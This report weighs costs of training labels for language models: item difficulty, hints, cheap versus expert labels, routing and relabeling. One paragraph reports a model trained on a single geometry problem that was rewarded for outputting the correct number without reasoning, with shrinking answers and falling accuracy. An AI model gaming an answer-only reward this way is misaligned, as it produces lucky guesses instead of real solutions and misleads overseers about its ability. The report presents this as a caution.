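The most useful difficulty may depend on model size. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better when trained without the hardest mathematics problems. The smaller amount of data doesn't explain the gain, because a random subset of the same size gave worse results than the full dataset. At 3 billion parameters, overall accuracy was almost the same with or without the hard problems (47.0% and 46.9%). The researchers expect the pattern to reverse for models above 70 billion parameters, but they didn't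 test any.

### One item under several names

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use labels such as "hard" and "medium" for different pass rates. In *Chart-RL* (2026), for example, training on "hard" questions about charts improved scores on two tests by 17% and 11.5%, while training on easy ones lowered them by about 1%. The model already got about 20% of those hard questions right before training. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), however, "hard" competition problems are ones the model failed in all eight attempts.

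| Work | Name for the items | Definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pikus and colleagues | Hard | Tenth of the pool with the lowest pass rates |
| *Chart-RL* | Hard | Accuracy of about 20% at the start |
| Li and colleagues | Moderately hard | 2 to 4 of 8 answers right |
| Bae and colleagues | Intermediate | Best results at 30% to 70% |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | Medium | At least 1 of 8 answers right |
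| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | Hard | 0 of 8 answers right |

An item with a pass rate of 20% would fit among the hard chart questions, but it has an 83% chance of counting as medium under the "at least 1 of 8" definition. Under that definition, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.6 after training on medium problems, 46.7 after training on the full dataset, and 35.5 after training on hard problems, compared with 36.1 before training. This is strong evidence against training on problems that the model almost never solves, but it doesn't conflict with the results for the hardest tenth of GSM8K.

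The evidence therefore supports buying labels for items that the current model sometimes solves, and not for items it nearly always solves. It is still unclear whether items with a starting pass rate of 10% are better than items with a rate of 50%, and the answer probably depends on the model and on how long the lab trains it.

AI developers seem to buy tasks on a similar basis. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One described a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, and said a lab might drop a task once its pass rate reached about 70%.

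The lab also has to update its pass rates, because they change quickly. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 problems through ordinary GRPO training. Of the 270 that began in the medium range, only 56 were still there at the end, although the overall ranking from easy to hard had changed much less. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes measuring pass rates again between major stages of training and removing the problems that had become too easy. Like the other methods of selecting problems during training, this saves computing but not expert labels.

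### Items the model never solves

Items that a model never solves can make up a large part of a dataset. In *SPEED-RL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model failed all 50 attempts on 25.8% of 1,000 sampled mathematics problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did so on 34%. If the 25.8% figure held for a medical lab that spent $1 million on labels for randomly chosen items of equal price, about $258,000 would go to labels that GRPO couldn't use at first. Those labels might become useful later, since which items go unsolved depends on the model. *Projected Distillation* lists 1,991 problems from one collection that Qwen3-8B never solved in 16 attempts, and 4,046 for the older OLMo-2-7B.

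After 128 failures, a pass rate of 2.3% is still compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. The model may also have reached the limit on answer length, which makes easy problems look hard when it is strict. The item may also be impossible or have a wrong answer key. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with no successes is acceptable only if a second person has solved it without seeing the answer. That check costs nearly as much as another label, but it prevents the lab from using hundreds of attempts on a broken item.

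**Training on easier items.** Progress on easier items may not make the impossible ones solvable. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) took 256 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times each and added 256 problems with pass rates of about 30%. The model trained on this mix improved faster on the hard problems at first, but then leveled off and solved fewer of them than a model trained on the hard problems alone. Adding problems with pass rates of about 60% was even worse. The researchers attribute this to training concentrating on problems where the model already earns rewards, at the expense of the others.

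*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in two 3-billion-parameter models. Training on hard problems alone was much slower than training on the full dataset, but with 128 attempts at each problem, the resulting models solved more of those that the original models couldn't. A lab may therefore prefer a mixture for quick gains in average accuracy, but may need a separate run on hard items to get its model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

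**Hints.** The lab can give the model the beginning of a correct solution and let it finish. In *GHPO* (2025), for instance, a model repeatedly failed to find how many whole-number lengths the third side of a triangle can have if the other two sides are 5 and 7. The system then added half of the reference solution to the question.

Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening of a human solution that, used as a hint, let the model succeed at least once. They trained on equal numbers of problems with and without these hints. The gains carried over to the problems without hints, and the model solved about 13% more of the hard problems than when it was trained on any of the mixtures of easy and hard problems. The method in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the hint's length to reach a chosen success rate, which in effect turns an impossible item into a medium one.

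Training with hints can teach the model to depend on them. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) reweight the hinted answers to steer training back toward the original question. Their method scored an average of 3.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO across standard mathematics tests.

Hints can take more expert time because they require a written solution, whereas ordinary GRPO may need only a final answer. An expert doesn't need to write the solution if a model has already produced a correct one. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes a method that uses the openings of rare correct answers from earlier sampling as hints. This replaces expert time with compute, but it can't help with an item that no model has ever solved.

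A lab that has paid for full expert solutions could use them for supervised fine-tuning. Qu and colleagues did this before reinforcement learning and got poor results. Long fine-tuning made the model memorize the solutions and left too little variety in its answers. After shorter fine-tuning, it couldn't reliably write in its own style or the experts'. The same solutions worked better as hints. These were mathematics problems, and an expert's text may be more useful when the model lacks a fact, such as the signs of a rare disease.

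The lab can also give wrong answers partial credit. When all the answers in a group fail, *VeriGate* (2026) compares them by checking their individual steps. Similarly, a medical rubric can give credit for a useful test even if the final diagnosis is wrong. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can magnify small differences. If half the answers score 0.40 and half score 0.42, the advantages are the same as if half scored 0 and half scored 1. The model may therefore learn from a 0.02 difference that is only noise from an automated grader.

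When only the final answer is checked, a rare success on a very hard item may be a lucky guess. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a model trained repeatedly on a single geometry problem, for which it sometimes wrote the correct number with no reasoning. Over 58 steps, its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on a general mathematics test fell from 65% to 48%. A lab that trains on very hard items should therefore have experts read some of the rewarded answers. It can also watch for a sudden drop in answer length, which in this case came before the drop in accuracy.

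## Combining cheap labels with expert labels

A lab can get some of its labels from non-experts or from a model. These weak labels are cheaper but less accurate than expert labels. A medical student might grade an answer for a tenth of what a physician charges, and a language model for much less than that. The lab can train on both kinds of label, or choose a labeler for each item.

### Weak labels first, accurate labels second

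Mallen and Belrose measured how best to divide a budget between weak and accurate labels. They used yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a question about a short passage is right. They trained the language model Llama-3 8B first on weak labels and then on a separate set of accurate ones. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a model one-sixteenth the size that they had fine-tuned on the same task.

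An accurate label cost $1 and a weak one $0.10. The table shows the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three tasks, and the mix of labels that produced it. Guessing would give 50%. The label counts are for a lab that spends its whole budget.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak share of money | Weak labels | Accurate labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 170 | 0 |
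| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 650 | 0 |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% | about 1,220 | about 135 |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% | about 420 | about 980 |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 4,097 |

A weak label costs a tenth as much as an accurate one, so if a fraction f of the labels are weak, they account for 0.1f / (0.1f + 1 − f) of the spending. With a budget of $257, nine labels in ten are weak, but the lab still spends slightly more on accurate ones. With $1,025, about three in ten are weak, and they cost only about $42 in total.

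Mallen and Belrose divide the results into three regimes. In the quantity-dominant regime, at $65 or less, the lab should buy only weak labels. In the mixed regime, at a few hundred dollars, it should buy both weak and accurate labels. In the quality-dominant regime, from roughly $1,000 upward, it should buy only accurate labels. The upper boundary isn't sharp, since the best mix at $1,025 still contains some weak labels, but this hardly matters because only 4% of the money is involved.

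The regimes arise because the two kinds of label have different learning curves. Weak labels are right often enough to improve the model, and a dollar buys ten of them. The model can become more accurate than the weak labels it is trained on, because it learned much of what the task requires in pretraining, but these gains level off. Accurate labels can take the model further, though a small budget buys too few of them to train it properly. A medium budget can pay for enough weak labels to reach the plateau and some accurate ones to go beyond it. With a large budget, accurate labels are enough on their own.

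With a budget of $257, mixing $0.10 weak labels with accurate labels gained at least 14 points over buying accurate labels alone. When weak labels cost $0.50 instead, no split of the $257 got above 63%, including spending it all on accurate labels. With a budget of $4,097, the price of weak labels made no difference because the best plan didn't include any.

A better prompt removed part of this advantage. With two weakly labeled examples in each prompt, fine-tuning on accurate labels alone reached 73% accuracy at $257, although the result varied by about 10 points between runs. Adding these examples also raised accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%. Accurate labels mattered for fine-tuning but made little difference in the prompt examples.

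### What the assumed prices leave out

The accurate labels in this experiment were the tests' existing answers, so no expert was paid $1 to provide one. Mallen and Belrose describe their dollar as a fictitious currency tied to the cost of one accurate label. Labels for the problems they have in mind would cost far more, so each budget is better read as the number of accurate labels it could buy.

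With $1 million, a medical lab could buy about 750 hard labels at the illustrative price of $1,330 each, which is in or near the mixed regime. At $7.70 each, it could instead buy about 130,000 easy labels, which is far into the quality-dominant regime. If the same boundaries applied, the lab should mix weak and expert labels for diagnostic puzzles but buy only expert labels for routine questions. They may not apply, because the experiment covered only yes-or-no tasks that the models could mostly already do.

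The budgets also leave out the cost of training the weak labeler. Mallen and Belrose trained it on 8,000 accurate labels, which at $1 each would cost almost twice their largest listed budget. Their results therefore apply to a lab that can buy weak labels from an existing source, such as medical students or a general-purpose model, but not to one that has to train its own weak labeler.

### Larger models and better weak labels

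Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. In a separate test on MMLU, Mallen and Belrose used weak labels that were right 70% of the time. Even 1,024 accurate labels didn't reliably elicit the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, while 256 elicited most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so the researchers found no budget at which weak labels would have helped it.

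They call this weak evidence. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini to follow instructions, and that training may have made MMLU especially easy for it. Still, the results fit Shlegeris's suggestion that labs should buy fewer but better labels as models grow.

Better weak labels have the opposite effect. When a model eight times as large supplied the weak labels, training on them alone worked better and adding accurate labels helped less. These results don't show whether the best mix shifts toward weak or accurate labels when a lab's model and cheap labeler both improve.

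A lab could look for the best mix of weak and accurate labels on a small model first. When Wang and colleagues divided annotation budgets between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, many splits came within 2% to 10% of the best one. The range of good splits widened as models grew, and splits that worked for small models also worked for large ones. That may not hold for mixes of weak and accurate labels. Mallen and Belrose's results suggest that the best mix for a small model would include too many weak labels for a large one, so a lab should treat the share of weak labels in that mix as an upper limit.

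### Wrong solutions to hard problems

A wrong label can still contain useful information. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) asked whether a teacher who often fails on hard problems should attempt them anyway or solve easier parts of them correctly. They collected about 42,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions and had GPT-4o-mini break each problem into two or three subproblems. They replaced varying shares of the correct solutions, from 0% to 100%, with ones that ended in a wrong answer, and fine-tuned a Llama-3 8B model on each resulting dataset.

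The hard problems gave better results on all five tests, which ranged from high school competitions to college-level exams. Even when 90% of their final answers were wrong, solutions to hard problems beat subproblem solutions with only 10% wrong by about 11 points on MATH and 17 points on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. On several tests, they also beat subproblem solutions with no errors. As the share of wrong answers changed, accuracy on MATH varied by only 4.6 points for hard problems, compared with 9.4 points for subproblems.

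Most of the steps in wrong solutions were still right. He et al. read 60 wrong solutions from each of five models and counted the steps that were illogical or irrelevant. They didn't count a step as wrong if its only fault was using an incorrect number from an earlier step. In GPT-4o-mini's wrong solutions, 11.7% of steps were bad. At that rate, a solution of 13 steps, the average length in their sample, would contain one or two bad steps.

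Solutions with more bad steps were much worse for training, even when a similar share ended in a wrong answer:

| Source of solutions to hard problems | Wrong final answers | Bad steps in wrong solutions | Accuracy on MATH after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 11.7% | 44.8% |
| Command-R, August 2024 version | 87.7% | 40.0% | 32.8% |

An earlier version of Command-R, with 62.6% bad steps, gave worse results than GPT-4o-mini's subproblem solutions on four of the five tests. The rule to prefer hard problems therefore depends on how the teacher fails. The sources also differ in writing style and other ways, so bad steps may not have caused the whole gap.

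Part of the advantage of hard problems over subproblems may come from the amount of text. There were more subproblem solutions, but they averaged six steps each and contained about a quarter fewer steps in total. Hard solutions also show how to connect the parts of a long argument, which the tests required. Adding subproblems to hard problems helped only slightly. With half of the hard answers and a tenth of the subproblem answers wrong, the average score rose from 35.4% to 36.0%.

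Unlike written reasoning, a wrong grade or yes-or-no label contains no correct steps for a model to learn from. If 90% of a student's judgments on whether a diagnosis is correct are wrong, a model trained on them will learn to give the opposite of the right answer. If 50% are wrong, it would learn nothing. This may be why Hase and colleagues' noise test favored easy items, since its labels were answers to multiple-choice questions. A medical lab could reasonably buy a student's written reasoning about a difficult case after a physician has checked a sample for bad steps, but it would have little reason to buy the same student's one-word verdicts if they are often wrong.

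### How routing works

Routing means sending each item to an expert, a cheaper annotator or a model. Before anyone labels an item, the router must predict how much an expert's label would add. Published methods differ in what they predict and where they send difficult items.

**Predicting the model's mistakes.** *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) describes SANT, a method for labeling a whole dataset when experts label only part of it and a model labels the rest. SANT gives each item two scores between 0 and 1. The first, from active learning, estimates how much the item would help train the model. The second estimates the probability that the model would get the item wrong. A small network learns to estimate this probability from the items that experts have already labeled, using the item's text, the model's answer and the model's uncertainty about similar items. SANT multiplies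 the two scores and sends items with a high product to experts.

The researchers wanted the active-learning score to matter most at the start, so they raised it to a power that changes during labeling. The printed exponent is e^(τ − 0.2), where τ is the share of items labeled so far. This exponent grows as labeling proceeds, which makes the score more influential, not less as they intended. Anyone using the formula should therefore check its sign.

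The tests of SANT covered film reviews, a database of relationships and tags for scientific papers. When experts labeled half of the database items, the model got 72% of the rest right with SANT, compared with 65% with the best active-learning rule and 56% when experts received random items. Averaged over all budgets, SANT beat the best competing method by 0.5 points on reviews, 4.9 on the database and 4.5 on tags. It gave no improvement when experts labeled only 10% or 20% of the items, probably because the network had too few examples of the model's mistakes.

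**Using expert labels as examples.** Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Multi-fidelity Learning for Cost-effective Adaptation of Language Model*, divided 1,000 labels between people and GPT-3.5 to train a smaller model for finance and medicine. Each of five rounds had four steps:

1. Group similar unlabeled items and pick the one nearest the center of each group.
2. Send the picked items on which the small model is least confident to people.
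3. Have GPT-3.5 label the rest, with the most similar human-labeled items in its prompt.
4. Train the small model on both sets of labels.

The first round used about half of the 200 human labels, and each later round used fewer, so GPT-3.5 had many examples to draw on early. These labels were the datasets' existing answers. The table shows the small model's scores on two financial and two medical tests.

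| Training labels | Financial sentiment | News headlines | PubMedQA | MedQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 human and 800 GPT-3.5, routed | 47.9 | 81.1 | 73.8 | 68.0 |
| 200 human and 800 GPT-3.5, random items | 41.9 | 74.3 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| 1,000 human, random items | 43.8 | 75.5 | 68.9 | 70.2 |
| 1,000 GPT-3.5, random items | 38.6 | 71.0 | 65.9 | 47.1 |

With routing, 200 human labels plus 800 from GPT-3.5 beat 1,000 human labels on random items in three of the four tests. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, the same mixture also beat 600 human labels on all four. Without routing, the mixture always did worse than 1,000 human labels, so the gain came from how the researchers chose and used the items. Much of the gain came from using similar examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, since replacing them with random ones lowered scores by 4 to 7 points.

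MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was the exception. GPT-3.5 labeled only 51% of them correctly without examples and 59% when shown similar examples, so its 800 labels added many errors. Cutting the human labels from 200 to 50 lowered the MedQA score from 68% to 52%. Current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5 and answer most such questions correctly, so a lab repeating the experiment today might need fewer human labels on MedQA, but it could expect the same problem on any task where its cheap labeler is often wrong.

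**Sending difficult comparisons to models.** People may judge preference comparisons carelessly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) built a collection of these comparisons to train reward models, which score answers for use in reinforcement learning. People labeled a relatively small set, and the researchers picked out those that their current reward model judged wrongly or with low confidence. They then found similar unlabeled comparisons and sent them to a group of language models, with related human-labeled examples in the prompts.

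The number of similar comparisons the system retrieved depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people preferred. If p was 0.5 or lower, the system retrieved eight. Otherwise it retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so it retrieved one when p was 0.9. Human labels showed where the reward model was weak and guided the models that labeled more items there, but people didn't label all the difficult items themselves.

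Filtering the data with language models that saw no human examples raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding similar human-labeled examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with prompts without them. Adding 12 million more comparisons without filtering them did not improve on the starting model.

How people did the labeling mattered even more. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared three procedures:

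| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| The same, with notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI tools | 3.2 points |

Scores from the three groups of comparisons already differed by up to 0.6 points before relabeling, so the 0.4-point gain could be noise. The full procedure required annotators to look up facts and have a model run any code, but the final judgment was still theirs. A lab would have to weigh the gain against the extra hours these checks take. But the result suggests that a quick human preference may be worth little more than a model's.

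**Correcting suspicious model labels.** *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method that sends difficult comparisons to people. A language model first labels every comparison, and a reward model learns from those labels. The distribution of the reward model's scores helps identify comparisons that the language model probably labeled wrongly. People correct these labels, and the system keeps others that are very likely right. It then retrains the reward model on both sets and repeats the process.

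Routing can also take place between two models, with no person involved. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* proposes using a fast reward model for most comparisons and sending the ones it is uncertain about to a slower, more expensive language model. This saves computing during reinforcement learning, but both models can make the same mistake, which only an expert would notice.

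### Whether hard items are the ones worth an expert

Sending hard items to experts clearly helps when the goal is an accurate dataset and every item costs the same, because the expert replaces a label that would probably have been wrong. SANT's results support this, but part of its advantage comes from giving experts the hardest items, which raises the model's accuracy on the rest even if the model hasn't improved.

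There is much less evidence that hard items are the best for training. SANT's developers found no statistically significant evidence, on a separate set of test items, that training on hard items made a better model. In Mallen and Belrose's experiment, using the accurate labels on the most uncertain items raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257 and made no difference with $1,025. On MedQA, variety helped at least as much as difficulty: Zhang and colleagues scored 63.8% with random items, 65.2% with the least confident ones, 66.4% with items spread across different groups, and 68.0% with their full method.

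Price can reverse the case for hard items even when the goal is an accurate dataset. SANT and Zhang and colleagues' method both count labels instead of dollars. They also use existing answers as expert labels, so their simulated experts don't become less accurate as items get harder. A real expert is worth the money only where the expert is more accurate than the cheap labeler, as in this invented example:

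| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap labeler is right | 95% | 75% | 60% |
| Expert is right | 99% | 97% | 72% |
| Price of an expert label | $10 | $40 | $160 |
| Errors removed per $1,000 | 4 | 5.5 | 0.75 |

The cheap labeler makes the most mistakes on hard items, but the lab should send the experts medium ones. They cost a quarter as much, and the expert improves on the cheap labeler by 22 points instead of 12. Hard items would come out ahead only if correcting one of them were worth more than about seven times as much as correcting a medium one. That could be true for a lab whose main goal is better answers to diagnostic puzzles. A router should therefore rank items by

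(expert's accuracy − cheap labeler's accuracy) × value of a correct label / price of the expert label.

The lab can estimate the two accuracies by having experts and the cheap labeler label the same small sample at each difficulty level. On the hard items, someone would also have to determine which was right when the two disagree.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some items are too hard for any single expert, but experts may still know that some answers are wrong. A cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease may be sure it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such exclusions.

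Suppose a question has K possible answers, each in a different specialty. The lab picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is the one in that specialist's field. A "yes" gives the lab an ordinary label. A "no" rules out one option. If the model's answer is right, a correct exclusion never rules it out. If the model's answer is wrong, the exclusion rules it out with a probability of 1/(K − 1). Let q be the share of exclusions that leave the model's answer standing. Then

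accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

With four options, if 95% of exclusions do not rule out the model's answer, the model's estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. Reporting the 95% as accuracy would overstate this estimate by 10 percentage points.

Each exclusion contains less information than an ordinary label, so it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A exclusions to match the precision of one ordinary label, where A is the model's accuracy.

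| Options | Model's accuracy | Exclusions needed to match one ordinary label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 80% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 50% | 5 |
| 16 | 80% | 18.5 |
| 16 | 20% | 71 |

A "yes" from a specialist also gives the lab an ordinary label. With four options, a quarter of the answers will be "yes". If the model is 80% accurate, combining the estimates from both kinds of answer, with more weight on the more precise one, makes each question worth about 0.46 of an ordinary label. The method then saves money if a yes-or-no answer costs less than about 46% as much as a full diagnosis. With 16 options and a model that is 20% accurate, the answer has to cost less than about 8% as much.

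Yin and colleagues tested the method by simulating specialists' answers from known labels. On medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, exclusions alone gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8%, and ordinary labels gave 70.4%. Combining the two reduced the standard error from 0.96 to 0.73 points. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, exclusions alone were almost useless, with a standard error of 16 points.

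They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of prompting and combining language models. The search changed how the systems used their models but didn't train the models' weights. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests. The researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better in each case, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

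The formula relies on specialists being right when they rule out an answer. If 2% of exclusions wrongly eliminated the correct answer, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would appear to be about 76% accurate with four options and 56% accurate with 16. Overlapping specialties cause similar problems, as do specialists who answer "no" when unsure. The method also needs a list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest creating such lists for some open-ended problems, for example by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a program whether a bug comes from their part. That wouldn't work for a treatment plan that has to balance advice from several specialties.

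### Tasks that needed no expert labels

At the other extreme, a model may already know enough to label the items itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that searches for a set of labels that fit together. It starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and then repeatedly picks an item and gives it the label that the pretrained model considers most likely in light of all the other labels. It normally keeps a change that improves the whole set's score, which is

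α × (how well the model can predict each label from the others) − (number of contradictions).

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. Two different answers to the same arithmetic problem, for example, contradict each other if both are labeled "correct". Without the part that checks for contradictions, the search could give every item the same label, which would make each label easy to predict. The search can revise earlier labels, and it sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

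| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging solutions to school word problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (benchmark labels) |
| Judging claims about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (benchmark labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per item) |

The model's own labels performed within about a point of the benchmark labels and better than the crowdsourced ones. They also did better than randomly altered labels with the same overall accuracy. As with the wrong mathematics solutions, the labels' usefulness depended on more than the number of errors.

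Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons labeled by the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, and used that model to train an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and programming. The researchers suspect that the human labels were better for those two subjects, where answers are more clearly right or wrong. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so users or experts might have rated the two assistants differently.

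The method works only if the pretrained model has already learned a clear concept of what the labels mean. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and tested whether the method could identify the preferred poem in each pair. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the poems or the instructions revealed the preference. Model size also mattered on common misconceptions, where the method fell moderately short of benchmark labels with an 8-billion-parameter model but came close to them with a 70-billion-parameter one.

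Labels can also be consistent with one another but based on the wrong thing, such as the misleading features in Canavan and colleagues' tests. For example, if a model always marked the referring doctor's suspected diagnosis as correct, its labels would be easy to predict from one another and free of contradictions.

For routine medical questions, a capable model may therefore need few or no expert labels for training. The lab would still need experts for rules the model can't have learned, such as a hospital's own policy on when to refer a patient, or a treatment guideline written after pretraining. The lab should also have physicians label a random sample of items without seeing the model's labels. If the physicians mostly agree with each other but not with the model, the model's labels probably track something other than medical correctness, and adding more of them won't fix that.

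## Checking existing labels or labeling new items

A lab with some wrong labels can pay a second expert to relabel the same items or spend the money on labeling new ones. The better choice depends on the error rate, the cost of obtaining a new item, and whether experts tend to make the same mistakes.

### Majority votes

Suppose an item has two possible labels, three experts label it independently, and each is right with probability q. The majority is right if all three are right (probability q³) or exactly two are (probability 3q²(1 − q)). Adding these gives

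accuracy of the majority = q²(3 − 2q).

| Accuracy of one expert | Accuracy of the majority of three | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 99.97% | 1.0 points |
| 90% | 97.2% | 7.2 points |
| 79% | 88.6% | 9.6 points |
| 70% | 78.4% | 8.4 points |
| 60% | 64.8% | 4.8 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gain is largest when each expert is about 79% accurate. Nearly perfect experts leave few errors to fix, and the votes of experts who are nearly guessing add little information.

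A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member. If three physicians are 65%, 80% and 95% accurate, their majority is right 91% of the time, so the lab should use the third physician's answers alone if it knows which physician that is.

### What a wrong label costs in training

A model can learn from labels with random errors, but it needs more of them. If a share e of the labels is wrong, a common approximation is that each label is worth (1 − 2e)² as much as a correct one. Random errors shrink the average difference between the two classes by a factor of 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) compares single and repeated labels using a formula from learning theory that contains the same factor.

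Let a label cost 1 and an unlabeled item cost c. An item with one label then costs c + 1, and an item with three costs c + 3. Triple labeling is better value when

(1 − 2e₃)² / (1 − 2e)² > (c + 3) / (c + 1),

where e₃ = e²(3 − 2e) is the error rate of the majority. The left side is always below 2.25. If new items are free, the right side is 3, so new labels are better at every error rate. If items cost money, the answer can change:

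| Error rate | Value of an item with one label | Value of an item with three labels | Item price above which triple labeling wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.97 | 9 labels |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 4.1 labels |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.7 labels |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1 label |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.7 labels |

At an illustrative price of $7.70 per easy label and an error rate of 5%, triple labeling would be worth the cost only if each routine question cost the lab at least about $70 to obtain. For hard labels, at $1,330 each and an error rate of 30%, it would be worth the cost if each case history cost at least about $1,300 to obtain.

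The lab can save money by asking for the third vote only when the first two experts disagree. This gives the same majority and, at an error rate of 10%, takes an average of 2.18 labels per item instead of 3. Repeated labeling then becomes the better choice once a new item costs as much as two labels, rather than about four. At an error rate of 30%, this threshold falls from one label to 0.4.

These figures assume that all experts are equally accurate, every item is equally difficult, and experts' mistakes are independent. Shared mistakes weaken the case for voting. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, but half of these errors are on items that every physician gets wrong in the same way, perhaps because they all learned from an outdated guideline. A majority of three then reduces the error rate to 5.8% instead of 2.8%, and triple labeling is worthwhile only once an item costs about as much as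 eight labels. New labels from the same physicians would also repeat the shared mistakes, so the lab would need a different source of evidence.

### Simulations of repeated labeling

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, compared single and repeated labels on 12 datasets. They hid the true labels, simulated labelers who were right with a fixed probability, and trained decision trees on the simulated labels. When labelers were 60% accurate and an item cost three times as much as a label, buying five labels per item beat buying one on 11 datasets and tied on the other. The approximation above gives the same answer, since an item with five labels is worth 3.3 times as much as an item with one, for twice the price.

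The approximation can fail when items are free. On a mushroom dataset, Sheng and colleagues started with 100 items and labelers who were 60% accurate, and relabeling those items improved the classifier more than labeling new ones. Labeling new items was better when they started with 50 items and labelers who were 80% accurate.

Lin and colleagues' explanation is that random errors harm a decision tree more than the approximation assumes, because the tree can make a special rule for each mislabeled item. Errors do less harm to logistic regression, which draws one flat boundary between the classes and so has to average over many items. In their simulations with 500 labels from 75% accurate workers, single labels worked best for logistic regression and repeated labels worked best for decision trees.

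More features also make logistic regression more flexible. Lin and colleagues simulated workers who were 55% accurate on 12 real datasets. Repeated labels helped logistic regression on five of the datasets, all of which had at least 100 features.

Larger budgets favored single labels, because with enough items even a decision tree can learn to ignore random errors. For decision trees and 75% accurate workers, single labels overtook repeated ones at about 60,000 labels. With 55% accurate workers, this happened at about 4,000, because voting improves labels slowly when workers are close to guessing.

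### Rechecking only suspicious labels

A lab doesn't have to relabel everything. Suppose it has 10,000 labels, 10% of them wrong, and enough money for 2,000 more. By the same approximation, it can compare three plans:

- Labeling 2,000 new items gives the equivalent of 7,680 correct labels.
- Buying two more labels for each of 1,000 random old items gives the equivalent of about 6,630.
- Buying two more labels for each of 1,000 suspicious items, 57% of which are mislabeled, gives the equivalent of about 7,940.

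Rechecking labels is better here than labeling free new items only if at least 48% of the rechecked labels are wrong. A lab therefore needs a good way to find suspicious labels, and the new votes must be accurate on those items, which may be harder than average.

In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) tested these options with a budget of 12,000 labels. In the main experiments, they drew individual annotators' labels from existing datasets instead of simulating errors. To recheck labels, they labeled 10,000 items once, trained a model, and added two more labels for each of the 1,000 items with the largest loss. The table shows scores averaged over the models they tried.

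| Task | 12,000 items labeled once | 4,000 items labeled three times | 10,000 labeled once, 1,000 of them rechecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Answering questions about news | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Triple labeling did worst on every task with every model, including a large pretrained one, so using a flexible model doesn't by itself justify relabeling everything. Targeted rechecking did best in the table, but its lead over single labels was always smaller than the typical variation between training runs. A method that adjusts for label errors during training, without rechecking anything, did slightly better on the first two tasks.

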